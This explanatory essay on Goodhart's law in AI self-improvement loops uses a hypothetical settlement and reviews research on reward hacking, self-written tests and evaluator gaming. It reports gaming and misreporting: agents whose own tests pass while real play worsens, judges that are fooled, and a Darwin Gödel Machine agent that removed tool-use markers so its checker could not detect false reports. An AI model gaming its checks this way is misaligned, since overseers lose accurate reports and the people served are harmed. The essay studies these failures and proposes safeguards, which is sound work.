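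In the **regressional** form, choosing the highest score also tends to select for good luck. Suppose the system compares fifty plans after a single season. The winner's food store is large partly because the plan was good and partly because rain fell on the right fields. If the plans' true effects and the luck are normally distributed with equal variance, half of the winner's apparent advantage is luck, on average. The residents are disappointed but not harmed. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form to deal with, because one can use Bayesian statistics to discount the score in advance.

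In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range of conditions but not beyond it. For example, storing more grain keeps people better fed when the stores are often half empty, but once they hold three years' supply, more grain attracts rats without feeding people better. This form is harder to anticipate because past records contain no years when the stores were that full.

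In the **causal** case, the proxy and the goal rise together, but the proxy doesn't cause the goal. Happy villages may have had many houses because contented families stayed and built them. If so, building empty houses won't make anyone content. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains that intervening on one of the two may have no effect on the other.

In the **adversarial** case, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. For example, a household that wants more workers for its own fields could store damp grain just before the count to make farming there look unusually productive.

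*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a forum post, objects that the classification's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that the original law wasn't about the regressional form. The second objection seems right for a self-improvement loop. Regressional noise makes progress slower than it looks, but only the other forms turn progress into loss. Taking labour from care to raise the index is mostly extremal, because H and welfare rose together while there was idle labour and diverged only when it ran out.

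### The rise and fall in experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train a language model to score well on it. Collecting enough human judgements to plot a curve would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of the humans and called its score the "gold" score. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its judgements and optimised language models against those proxies.

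They optimized in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the original model, they used d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score R followed

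R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact.

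Larger proxy models and more training data delayed the decline and raised the peak. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, which is true of answers of ordinary length but not of extremely long ones.

These results date from the time of GPT-3, and a model stood in for the human judges. The experiments measure the gap between a proxy and the judgements used to train it, but not the gap between those judgements and what people want. The curves also support the general argument better than any particular prediction about settlements, because a reward model's omissions are accidental while the settlement's are built into its formula.

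Later work found related behaviour without any training. In Pan (2026), *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, a GPT-4 agent repeatedly rewrote its Twitter posts to make them more engaging. The posts became more engaging over successive rounds, but also more toxic, even when the prompt included an instruction to avoid toxicity. Having four such agents compete also increased both engagement and toxicity. Pan calls this *in-context reward hacking*, since the feedback changes what the model writes while its weights stay the same. The settlement's loop resembles this more than it resembles Gao's experiments, because it also revises plans rather than weights.

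The two sets of experiments differ on whether larger models make the problem worse. Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters overoptimized no more than one with 1.2 billion. In Pan's experiments with the Claude 3 family, larger models produced more side effects. One possible reason is that an external training procedure guided the search in Gao's experiments, whereas Pan's models had to think of the improvements themselves, so a better writer was also a better optimizer. If that is right, the settlement should expect a more capable planner to reach the bottom rows of the table sooner.

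### When errors in the index do little harm

An incomplete proxy can be good enough up to a point. In the settlement it was good enough for the first 60 units of labour, and a system that stopped there would have greatly helped the residents. Developers also routinely train useful language models on imperfect reward models. But it is hard to know when to stop, because H keeps rising after welfare starts to fall.

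A more technical version of the objection concerns the kind of error in the proxy. Suppose the proxy equals the true value V plus an error X. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome of optimising the proxy depends heavily on how often extreme errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if its extreme values become rare more slowly than at any exponential rate. Personal wealth is heavy-tailed, while adult height is *light-tailed*, and no adult is ten times as tall as another.

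If the error in the score is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, selecting for ever higher scores yields ever higher true value, even though selection also favours lucky errors. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value isn't, the highest scores come almost entirely from errors. The selected plans are then no better on average than plans picked without looking at the score. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

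Suppose one in a thousand plans for the settlement triggers a bug that multiplies the recorded grain by a hundred. The chance that a search includes such a plan rises from about 1 percent with ten plans to more than 99 percent with 5,000. When the search does include one, that plan will be selected whether or not it feeds anyone.

Developers usually try to limit such damage with a *KL penalty*, which lowers a model's reward as it moves away from the original model. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose the model gives an answer with an enormous score t, but only with probability c/t. Its average score rises by about c however large t is, and the larger t is, the less the model has to change. It can therefore get a high reward with almost no penalty, without doing anything more of value.

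They also looked at the scores from two open reward models to see which case applied. The evidence pointed mostly to light tails, although one test on random text was ambiguous. A targeted search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to exploit in the way the theorem describes. But light tails and independence together should have prevented the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues favour the explanation that the errors weren't independent, so answers with large errors also tended to be bad.

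The independence assumption also fails in the settlement. The index is wrong because it leaves out care and maintenance, and the plans that neglect these most have the most labour left for food and houses.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, worked out what happens without independence when both the goal and the error follow a normal distribution. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. Among plans that score above a high threshold m, the expected value of the goal is roughly

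m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

If the goal varies more than the error (a > b), this is always positive, and the goal keeps rising with the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign* because the goal rises even as its correlation with the proxy among the top plans approaches zero.

The benign result requires a > b. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the same formula gives −m/4, so every rise in the score lowers the goal, even without heavy tails. Once all the labour is in use and every gain in H comes at the expense of care, one would expect a negative covariance that outweighs the goal's own variance. Light tails are therefore reassuring when the error is measurement noise, but not when the index omits something people need.

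Errors in a score can do harm even if they average zero. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which only mediocre plans have noisy scores, while very good and very bad plans are scored exactly. The highest scores then all belong to mediocre plans. Kwa and colleagues report that the expected true value of the top scorers tends to 0, the average, while a direct calculation gives 1, the upper edge of the mediocre range. In either case, searching for higher scores stops producing better plans.

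How the error depends on the goal can matter as much as how large the error gets. When the two are independent, a thicker-tailed error does more damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that a power-law error with a thicker tail than the goal's can even make the score and the goal move in opposite directions among the top scores. But Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a heavy-tailed error that depends on the goal and drives it to its minimum, and in that case a lighter tail makes the goal fall faster.

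### Searching without an objective

If optimizing an index causes the harm, the loop could run without one. *Novelty search* rewards a candidate for differing from earlier candidates, regardless of performance. Since it has no goal, there seems to be nothing to game.

To judge novelty, the system still has to measure how much a plan differs from earlier ones, and that distance becomes the score. If the distance counts changes in working hours, a plan that has everyone farm at midnight scores as highly novel. A more sophisticated loop might ask a language model which plans are interesting, but then the model is the evaluator and "interestingness" is the proxy. The loop can raise that score with plans that are interesting to read but would create bad places to live.

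Nothing in novelty search pushes care towards zero season after season, but the search will probably try a settlement without any care at some point, because that would be new. In a simulation this harms nobody, and the residents may learn something from it. In the settlement itself, nobody would nurse the sick for a season. And when the residents want to choose one of the many plans to live under, they need some way to rank them, which could again leave out something important.

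### Weaker search, floors and revision

Three remedies follow from the premises. The loop can search less hard, it can leave certain things alone, or people can keep changing the index.

The best-known proposal for weakening the search is Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, from 2016. It starts from a set of ordinary plans, such as those the residents used before the system arrived, and picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q instead of taking the best one. With q = 0.1, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as it was under ordinary behaviour. If one season in a thousand was disastrous for the sick under the residents' plans, at most one in a hundred will be under the quantilizer. This guarantee doesn't depend on knowing what makes a season disastrous, so it is especially useful when part of the true objective is unwritten.

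A drawback of the quantilizer is that it also passes up most of the benefit of unusually good plans. Restraint does not make the index informative, either. Kwa and colleagues analysed a similar rule, which accepts any plan above a threshold, and found that heavy-tailed errors again leave the accepted plans no better than average once the threshold is high enough.

A self-improvement loop could also lose the guarantee without anyone noticing. If the plans kept in one round become the ordinary behaviour for the next, an outcome's probability can rise up to tenfold in each round. After three rounds, an outcome that started at one in a thousand could be nearly certain. Keeping the guarantee requires comparing every round with the same original behaviour, which limits how far the loop can improve on that behaviour.

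Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot holds every unmentioned attribute at its current level, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is also a gain in welfare. In the settlement, a minimum of 10 units each for care and maintenance would stop the loop at the second row of the table.

Optimising the index keeps pushing care down towards its floor, so care would stay at 10 units. The floor doesn't have to be exact. With any floor between 10 and 40 units for each of the two activities, the loop ends within about 5 percent of the best possible welfare. The residents only need to know that the right number of nurses isn't close to zero. But they do have to name the things that need a floor, and they can't set one for common meals if nobody has thought of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise consider it hard to protect a large and unknown set of attributes.

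Another approach gives the system a target range for each value and relies on it to stay within those ranges. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) tested how well language models do this. They used two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, and ran each test ten times per model, with 100 steps per run. At every step, the model chose how much to add to a quantity that also drifted at random. The model lost points when the quantity moved more than 10 away from its target.

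Both models mostly succeeded when they had one quantity to manage. When they had two independent quantities, they often managed well for a while and then drove one quantity far beyond its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini added more and more to the second quantity until it exceeded its target of 100 by almost 11,000. On one of the last steps, the model earned 325 points for consumption and lost around 110,000 for overshooting.

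In another test, the model divided up to 10 units per step between two goals with logarithmic returns, much like the settlement's activities. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started out fairly balanced, but from the eleventh step on it gave all 10 units to the first goal. The first goal finished at 1,076 and the second at 154. An explicit hint to keep the goals in balance helped but didn't prevent such failures.

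Pihlakas and Kuriakose say this isn't true gaming, because the models lost points by doing it. They showed the models every reward separately, so even a complete index may not protect what people value if the system drifts into maximizing one part of it. They identified the patterns by reading the logs and reported no overall failure rates, so the results show that the failure happens but not how often, and newer models may do better. For the settlement, the safer choice is a few lines of ordinary code that reject any plan with fewer than 10 units of care. This would work however the planning model behaves, as long as it can't edit those lines.

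People can also revise the index periodically as conditions change. At the second row of the table, one more unit of labour does about twice as much good in care as in farming. If the residents noticed this, they could replace H with an index of care and maintenance, and labour would return to those tasks. They would soon have to revise the index again, because the new one is just as incomplete and the system would eventually move all labour out of farming.

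Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeatedly revising the proxy can work. At each review, the person puts the attributes that currently matter most at the margin into the proxy. Small enough changes that raise the proxy then also raise welfare. The proof assumes that the robot doesn't waste resources, because if it is wasteful enough, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. The robot must also change the world slowly compared with how fast people can react.

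Revision works better when combined with floors. If the robot trades off only the attribute that matters most at the margin against the one that matters least, and holds everything else fixed, repeated reviews lead to the best possible state. The settlement would need two reviews after the second row. The first would move 15 units from food to care, raising welfare to 19.49, and the second would move 15 from building to maintenance, raising it to 20.

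Gao and colleagues made a similar calculation for reward models. If developers collect fresh human judgements k times over the same total amount of training, their formula predicts that the final gold score will be higher by βd log k. Going from one round of judgements to ten would therefore help as much as going from ten to a hundred. They derived this from the fitted curve under simplifying assumptions and did not test it. Collecting fresh judgements also does not reduce the regressional part of the error.

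Revising the index requires people to know, at each review, how much an extra hour of care is worth to them compared with an extra hour of farming. They also have to find time to work this out, even though they chose a quick score to save time. They could leave the revisions to the system, but then it would be rewriting the index that scores its own plans.

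## When the loop writes its own tests

In the cases so far, the loop optimized a fixed index. When the loop defines its own proxy, the score can also rise because the measure changed, and the loop's keep-or-discard rule treats that rise the same as a real improvement.

### Fifty names off the roll

Suppose the constructed settlement has grown to 1,000 residents, and the system has added a term to its index, the share of people on the residents' roll who are healthy. At the start of the season, 900 are healthy, or 90 percent. The system then removes 50 of the ill people from the roll. The share rises to 900 out of 950, or 94.7 percent, though nobody has recovered.

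The system might remove people from the roll without intending to deceive anyone. If it also uses the roll to assign shifts, removing people who have been in bed for months makes the shift plans more accurate, because those people never turn up. A human clerk might have done the same. The removal also raises the share of people on the roll who are healthy, and the loop keeps the change because the score went up.

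To separate the two sources of a higher score, write V(π, T) for the score that plan π gets on test T. If the system changes the plan from π to π′ and the test from T to T′, the total change in the score is

V(π′, T′) − V(π, T) = [V(π′, T) − V(π, T)] + [V(π′, T′) − V(π′, T)].

The first bracket is what the new plan gains on the old test, and the second is what the new test adds. In the roll example, the first is zero and the second is 4.7 percentage points.

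Scoring the old and new plans on the same test removes the apparent gain, because both score 94.7 percent with the shorter roll. But the 50 people are still off the roll. As long as they stay off it, nursing them cannot raise the score, and a later plan can take away their nurses without lowering it. The damage therefore comes in later rounds, where a same-test comparison cannot detect it.

### Ten rounds of Atari

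In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that play Atari games, and gave the models control over both the plan and the test. Each run started with a weak program and a few tests. In each of ten rounds, the agent read the code, the feedback and its own test results, then submitted new versions of the program and the tests. The tests produced a self-score between 0 and 1, typically the share of tests the program passed.

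The researchers measured real play separately by averaging the program's score over 30 full games, six on each of five hidden random seeds. The agents had no access to these games or their results. The hidden games also ran under slightly different conditions. For example, the game sometimes repeated the previous joystick move instead of using the new one.

Seven models each tried five games without any protection against bad changes:

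| Game | Random play | Human play | Best of the seven models | Models below random | Lowest self-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 19.1 | 1 | 0.77 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −16.2 | 6 | 0.83 |
| Space Invaders | 148.0 | 1,668.7 | 310.0 | 3 | 0.86 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 110.0 | 3 | 0.70 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307.3 | 6,951.6 | 1,572.3 | 2 | 0.81 |

All 35 model-game pairs ended with a self-score of at least 0.70, yet 15 of the programs played worse than random. GPT-5.5 had a perfect self-score in every game, but its Seaquest program scored zero. Gemini-3-Flash, the only model whose programs beat random play in all five games, had an average self-score of 0.84.

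Six programs lost every point in Pong, for a score of −21, but random play loses nearly every point too, so calling them "worse than random" overstates the problem. In the other games, 9 of 28 programs scored below random play.

A self-score of 0.9 also didn't mean 90 percent of good play, because the agents chose what to test. The self-score ended up high however well or badly the program played, so it gave the loop almost no guidance. Some of the gap may also come from the changed conditions in the hidden games, since an agent that tested thoroughly in the ordinary game could still have been unprepared for them. This makes it harder to judge self-written tests from the study, though a settlement also faces changed conditions whenever next year's weather differs from this year's.

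### Which of these failures are gaming

Guo and colleagues distinguish failure to discover from failure to retain. In a failure to discover, the agent never finds a useful program even though its tests pass, as with the six programs that lost every point at Pong. In a failure to retain, the agent finds a program that works but later edits it away, and its tests come to contain the same mistakes as the new program. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while the pass rate on its tests stayed near 1.00.

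Reward hacking requires the proxy score to rise. A program that plays Pong badly but passes useless tests from the start shows only incompetence. If the program fails at first and the agent then rewrites the tests until it passes, that is reward hacking, whatever the agent intended, because the score has risen without any improvement in play.

The Breakout run is harder to classify. Play got much worse, dropping from 17.6 to 7.5, while the pass rate started close to its maximum and stayed there. This doesn't fit the definition of reward hacking from Skalse and colleagues, which requires the proxy to rise. It may be just as bad for the owner of the loop, because the pass rate doesn't distinguish the better program from the worse one.

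Agents also game fixed tests that other people wrote, but a rule against tampering can at least keep those tests from being changed. Guo and colleagues tried two rules for self-written tests on Breakout. Under one, the agent could only make its tests stricter. Under the other, each new program had to beat a trivial baseline on the agent's tests. For four of the six models compared, both rules led to worse play than no rule. The main problem therefore can't have been that agents visibly weakened their tests. A test can become stricter about something irrelevant, and a program can beat a trivial baseline while being much worse than the version it replaces.

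### What a gate can learn from its own evidence

Call whatever decides to accept or reject a change a *gate*. Guo and colleagues give a lower limit on the errors of any gate that relies only on evidence available to the agent. Let α be the chance that it rejects a harmless change, and β the chance that it accepts a harmful one. Let P₊ and P₋ be the probability distributions of the evidence after harmless and harmful changes. Then

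α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

TV is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 when the evidence has the same distribution for both kinds of change, and 1 when the evidence is always enough to tell which kind it was.

The proof is short for a gate that makes no random choices. The gate accepts whenever the evidence falls in a certain set, which happens with probability 1 − α after a harmless change and β after a harmful one. These two probabilities can differ by at most TV, so 1 − α − β is at most TV.

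Suppose the settlement's system passes all its own tests after 95 percent of harmless changes and 85 percent of harmful ones, and the gate has no other evidence. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.10, so the gate's two error rates must add up to at least 90 percent. If the gate accepts every change that passes and rejects the rest, it rejects 5 percent of the harmless changes and accepts 85 percent of the harmful ones. Rejecting half of the passing changes at random would cut the share of harmful changes accepted to 42.5 percent, but raise the share of harmless changes rejected to 52.5 percent.

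Rereading the same test results more carefully can't get below that limit. Getting below it requires evidence that tends to differ when a change is harmful. Self-written tests can supply such evidence, and Guo and colleagues stress that the bound doesn't rule this out. If harmful changes passed only 5 percent of the time, the limit would fall from 0.90 to 0.10.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove a different limit, which applies even to a gate that can read the candidate's code. They construct a program that runs the gate on its own code. The program behaves badly if the gate would accept it and well if the gate would reject it, so the gate is wrong either way. This means no automatic gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else. Gates that use random numbers and are wrong at most a third of the time are impossible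 for the same reason.

This proof matters mainly for loops that rewrite software, because an output such as a planting schedule can't run the gate that tests it. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that the result for a single gate is close to Rice's theorem, published in 1953.

The case of a gate that measures only a limited stretch of behaviour is more relevant to the settlement. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate can be fully reliable about the limited score, but they also construct a chain of changes in which each step raises that score and lowers the true one. For example, a gate that measured each season perfectly would accept a series of plans that each skipped a little more roof repair, gaining one unit of grain that season but losing two in later years.

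### SEAL and the value of going back

To block harmful changes, Guo and colleagues built the Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop, or SEAL. The agent still writes and uses its own tests, but they no longer decide what the loop keeps. Each round works as follows:

1. The agent submits a new program together with its new tests.
2. A fixed piece of code outside the agent's control plays both the current program and the new one on hidden games. These audit games are separate from the ones that the researchers use to measure real play.
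3. SEAL accepts the new version if its audit score c is at least b − δ, where b is the current program's score and δ is a small allowance for noise.
4. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the change. After a rejection, the loop restores the old program and the old tests together.

The agent can't pick easy games for the audit, and it has little to optimize against because it never learns the audit score. When Guo and colleagues revealed the score in another version, average play on Breakout got worse for five of the six models and didn't change for the sixth. With Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, the average fell from 35.1 to 12.7, although results under SEAL varied widely between that model's three runs.

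SEAL's allowance for a drop in score is the larger of a fixed minimum and a set fraction of the current score. Because the loop compares each version only with the last accepted one, small losses can add up. With an allowance of 5 percent, ten accepted changes that each lowered the score by 5 percent would leave only about 60 percent of the original score. Also comparing each version with the best one so far would catch this.

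Six models played Breakout better on average with SEAL than without protection. Gemini-3-Flash rose from 7.9 to 30.0, about the level of human play. But some of these runs may have included more candidate programs than others, so Guo and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in which four models got the same number of proposals under each condition. One condition was the agent's own gate, which used the agent's tests but, like SEAL, restored the previous program and tests after a rejection. The table compares the four models' averages from this comparison with their averages from the earlier runs.

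| Breakout, average of four models | No protection | Agent's own gate with rollback | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal number of proposals | 7.7 | 13.9 | 15.4 |
| Earlier runs, proposals not equalized | 7.5 | 10.1 | 18.3 |

With equal proposals, the agent's own gate with rollback provided about four fifths of the total gain, and the hidden audit added only 1.5 points. On average, programs ended 6.9 points below their own best without protection, 0.5 points below with the agent's own gate, and 0.4 points below with SEAL. All three conditions reached similar peaks, so the benefit came from keeping good programs instead of overwriting them.

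In the earlier runs, by contrast, rollback under the agent's own gate accounted for only about a quarter of the gain. There were three of these runs per model, whereas Guo and colleagues call the equal-proposal comparison a pilot. Equalizing the proposals is the better design, but it is still uncertain how much of the gain comes from rollback and how much from the audit. A gate that rejected changes at random would have helped separate the two, because rejecting any change gives the agent fewer chances to overwrite a good program, but none of the six conditions had one.

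SEAL also matched or outperformed no protection in 11 of 12 comparisons on other games. Two models still lost every point at Pong, as one would expect from a method that protects good programs only after the agent finds them.

The hidden audit can itself be wrong. In one longer Breakout run, SEAL accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, while real play fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected 19 later candidates because their audit scores were much lower, so the worse program stayed in place. The audit probably used too few games to rank two similar programs correctly, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. The agent could hardly have aimed at the audit, because it never saw it.

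A settlement can't copy SEAL's central step, because it can't run two plans from the same starting point and compare them.

### Judges that learn with the players

Games have a score that researchers can hide. Open-ended writing and planning have no such score, so developers often use a language model as the judge, sometimes the same model that produced the work. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this arrangement on grade-school maths problems, where a hidden answer key could reveal errors the judge missed.

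A small model from the Qwen3 family wrote four answers to each problem and judged them itself, without an answer key. It was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. After two rounds, the share of answers it accepted had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, but the accuracy of its answers was still about 0.20.

Because the model judged its own answers, the higher pass rate could have come from the judge becoming more lenient. To check, Zhou had the original, untrained judge grade wrong answers from before and after the first round of training. It accepted 65 percent of the earlier ones and 89 percent of the later ones, so training had made the mistakes more convincing even to a judge that hadn't changed.

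Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by preventing the model from reasoning step by step. With reasoning, accuracy was 76 to 88 percent and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only about 0.09 to 0.13. The gap can never exceed the share of wrong answers, because no pass rate exceeds 1. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks the model mostly gets wrong, which are also where people most want it to improve.

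Adding more judges helped, but a panel from three model families still accepted 55 percent of the wrong answers in the most favourable of three runs, even though it passed an answer only if all three judges accepted it. When Zhou used such a panel's verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41 to 73 percent. The share also rose for a larger judge not used in training.

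The remedy that worked was to have the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. The judge accepted 72 percent of wrong answers when the prompt only asked it to recompute, but 1.2 percent when it had to write its own answer first, with the candidate's still visible. In a separate test, the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate's answer. Training on those verdicts prevented the inflation but didn't make the model better at maths.

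This method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that either matches the judge's or doesn't. On programming tasks, committing to an answer first made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. A settlement has no single correct division of labour that a judge could write down in advance. Zhou leaves it to future research to extend the method to open-ended work, for example by having the judge commit to scoring criteria beforehand.

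### Evaluators that improve against an anchor

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets its evaluators evolve but chooses each replacement by its score on an *anchor*, a fixed set of examples with known answers or human labels. The evaluator with the highest cautious estimate of that score takes over.

The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator. For the roll, the system would discard the 90 percent score and rescore every plan before comparing them. In a control run that kept the old scores, the new evaluator hardly changed the ranking of the agents.

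For code, the anchor includes tests that run the program. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, adding an evolving code reviewer raised the share of held-out tasks solved from 75.0 to 82.1 percent. This is fairly strong evidence of real improvement, because the reviewer had no part in scoring those tasks.

Scientific papers have no such test. Iacob and colleagues anchored the reviewer to past acceptance decisions, but the writer had no anchor of its own. A panel of four model reviewers accepted 40.5 percent of the papers from the best evolved writer, compared with 21.8 percent from a writer evolved under a fixed reviewer. No human reviewed the generated papers. Zhou's panel results are a reason for caution, since several model judges can share the same weaknesses. Nothing shows that this explains the higher acceptance rate, though.

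The anchor can also differ from the work that the evaluator will judge. A reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted machine-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues responded by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting machine-written papers that the previous reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with 80 percent of the known decisions. But similar rates are correct only if the two sets of papers are about equally good, which the experiment did not establish.

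In proof writing, the best evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, against 4.07 for a hand-designed pipeline. But the lead depended on one of the three graders, which came from the same evolutionary search as the prover. Without that grader, the prover averaged 4.03 and the pipeline 4.08.

Iacob and colleagues argue that the system must keep using ground truth when it chooses evaluators, or the evaluation could drift. They also point out that this limits the evaluation to what the existing labels can measure.

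### An anchor where there is no ground truth

The accept-or-reject decisions in the paper-writing experiment were human judgements, and reviewers often disagree about papers. An anchor can therefore be fallible, but it has to contain information about success that the loop can't write, and the loop shouldn't be able to study the anchor in detail.

The settlement could check any revised index against past seasons. Suppose the residents look back over twelve seasons and agree that the winter of the fever was the worst. A revised index would have to rank that winter near the bottom before the system could use it. A roll that excludes long-term patients might make that winter look healthy, which would give the residents grounds to reject it. This check can't reveal a harm that has never occurred, but the residents only have to agree on a few clear cases, which is much easier than agreeing on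 a complete definition of doing well.

A current check could simply involve visiting people at home. Suppose visitors find untreated patients after 20 percent of harmless changes and 70 percent of harmful ones. A gate that rejects a change whenever visitors find untreated patients would wrongly reject 20 percent of harmless changes and wrongly accept 30 percent of harmful ones. These error rates add up to 0.50, compared with at least 0.90 for the system's own tests in the earlier example. The visitors would also find people whom the system had taken off the roll. They should keep the list of houses secret, because a system with access to it could send nurses only to those houses.

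Residents could also borrow Zhou's remedy by writing down at the start of a season what they would count as a bad result. They would then be less likely to change their standards after reading a persuasive report. We don't know whether this works as well for a settlement as it does for sums, and people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds.

Asking the same model again doesn't provide an independent check. Lu proves in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* that a majority vote among N runs of a checker has an error rate of at most e^(−N/18), if the runs are independent and each is right at least two thirds of the time. With 101 runs, the error rate would be below 0.4 percent. But repeated calls to one language model tend to share mistakes, so the bound doesn't apply, and even a unanimous vote doesn't show that the checker is measuring the right thing.

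### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a measure of how much of its own AI research and development Claude performs. The measure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which Raj describes in *AI is now building AI*. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI works without humans. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 percent of its AI R&D at that level in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large chunks of the work under close direction. No measured area was fully autonomous.

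Anthropic disclosed that its own models made the ratings, so Claude both does some of the work and helps measure its own share of it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods.

This is self-measurement, but there is no published evidence of gaming, which would require the ratings to have risen without a matching change in the work. There is also no sign that Anthropic selects new versions of Claude by their effect on the Index. If it did, the Index would be in the same position as settlement health.

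The roll example suggests that an outside checker should examine whether the list of tasks or the rater changed. If Claude led 26 of 100 equally weighted tasks and 20 human-led tasks dropped off the list, its share would rise to 32.5 percent without any change in how people worked. Its share could also rise if a newer model rated the August work more generously than an older one had rated February's. The checker could test for both problems by having one model rate the same tasks from both months. People could also rate a random sample before seeing Claude's ratings.

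According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Anthropic plans to bring in such checkers by embedding evaluators from several outside organisations and giving them access comparable to that of its employees.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an early outside assessment, though of a separate document, not the Index. METR, which evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, had access to extensive non-public data from Anthropic. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

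## How gaming is kept and spread from round to round

Gaming a single test produces one bad result, but a self-improvement loop can repeat the trick in later rounds. Because the trick raises the score, the loop keeps the version of the agent that uses it and starts the next round from that version. Later changes can come to depend on the trick, and removing it can lower the score.

### Three seasons of empty houses

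Suppose any building with a roof counts as a house in the constructed settlement. Both weights in the index are 1, so H is the tonnes of grain in store plus the number of houses. The builders finish four houses in an ordinary season.

| Season | What the new plan does | Grain | Houses counted | Houses fit to live in | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 100 | 50 | 50 | 150 |
| 1 | Puts up ten roofed shells instead of four finished houses | 100 | 60 | 50 | 160 |
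| 2 | Adds ten shells and sends the plasterers to the fields | 110 | 70 | 50 | 180 |
| 3 | Strips ten finished houses for timber and adds twenty shells | 110 | 90 | 40 | 200 |

The loop keeps all three plans, because each gives a higher H than repeating the plan before it. In season 1, for example, four finished houses would only have brought H to 154. The second and third plans work only because of the first. Shells need no plaster, which frees the plasterers. A stripped house still has its roof, so it still counts.

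In season 4 the system tries bringing the plasterers back to finish the shells. Grain falls to 100 tonnes, and the number of houses stays at 90 because the shells were already counted as houses. H drops from 200 to 190, so the loop rejects the repair. The trick left the settlement with four fewer houses in season 1, and by season 4 the keep-or-discard rule is keeping it in place.

Even rare exploits can accumulate if later rounds don't remove them. If each round has a 2 percent chance of introducing an exploit and none are removed, a run of 100 rounds has an 87 percent chance of ending with at least one. A bad change that doesn't raise the score can also survive if it is bundled with one that does. For example, if a single proposal combines a better crop rotation with a careless edit to the house count, the loop keeps or discards both.

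### The Darwin Gödel Machine incident

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code, which *Hyperagents* later extended. The agent produced an exploit of its evaluator. Over 80 rounds, its success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. The design assumes that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is a better programmer, and therefore better at editing its own code.

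The incident happened when the researchers gave the system a different goal. Language-model agents sometimes report using a tool, such as a test runner, when they haven't, and the researchers asked the system to reduce these false reports. They scored it with checking functions, hidden from the agent, that relied on special marker tokens recording tool use. One agent removed the markers, so the check could no longer detect false reports, and the agent got a high score without solving the problem.

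Someone has to look at what the agent changed to notice a hack like this, because the high score couldn't have revealed it. The archive makes that possible by keeping successive versions of the code in a family tree. Zhang and colleagues list sandboxing and the ability to trace changes among their safety measures.

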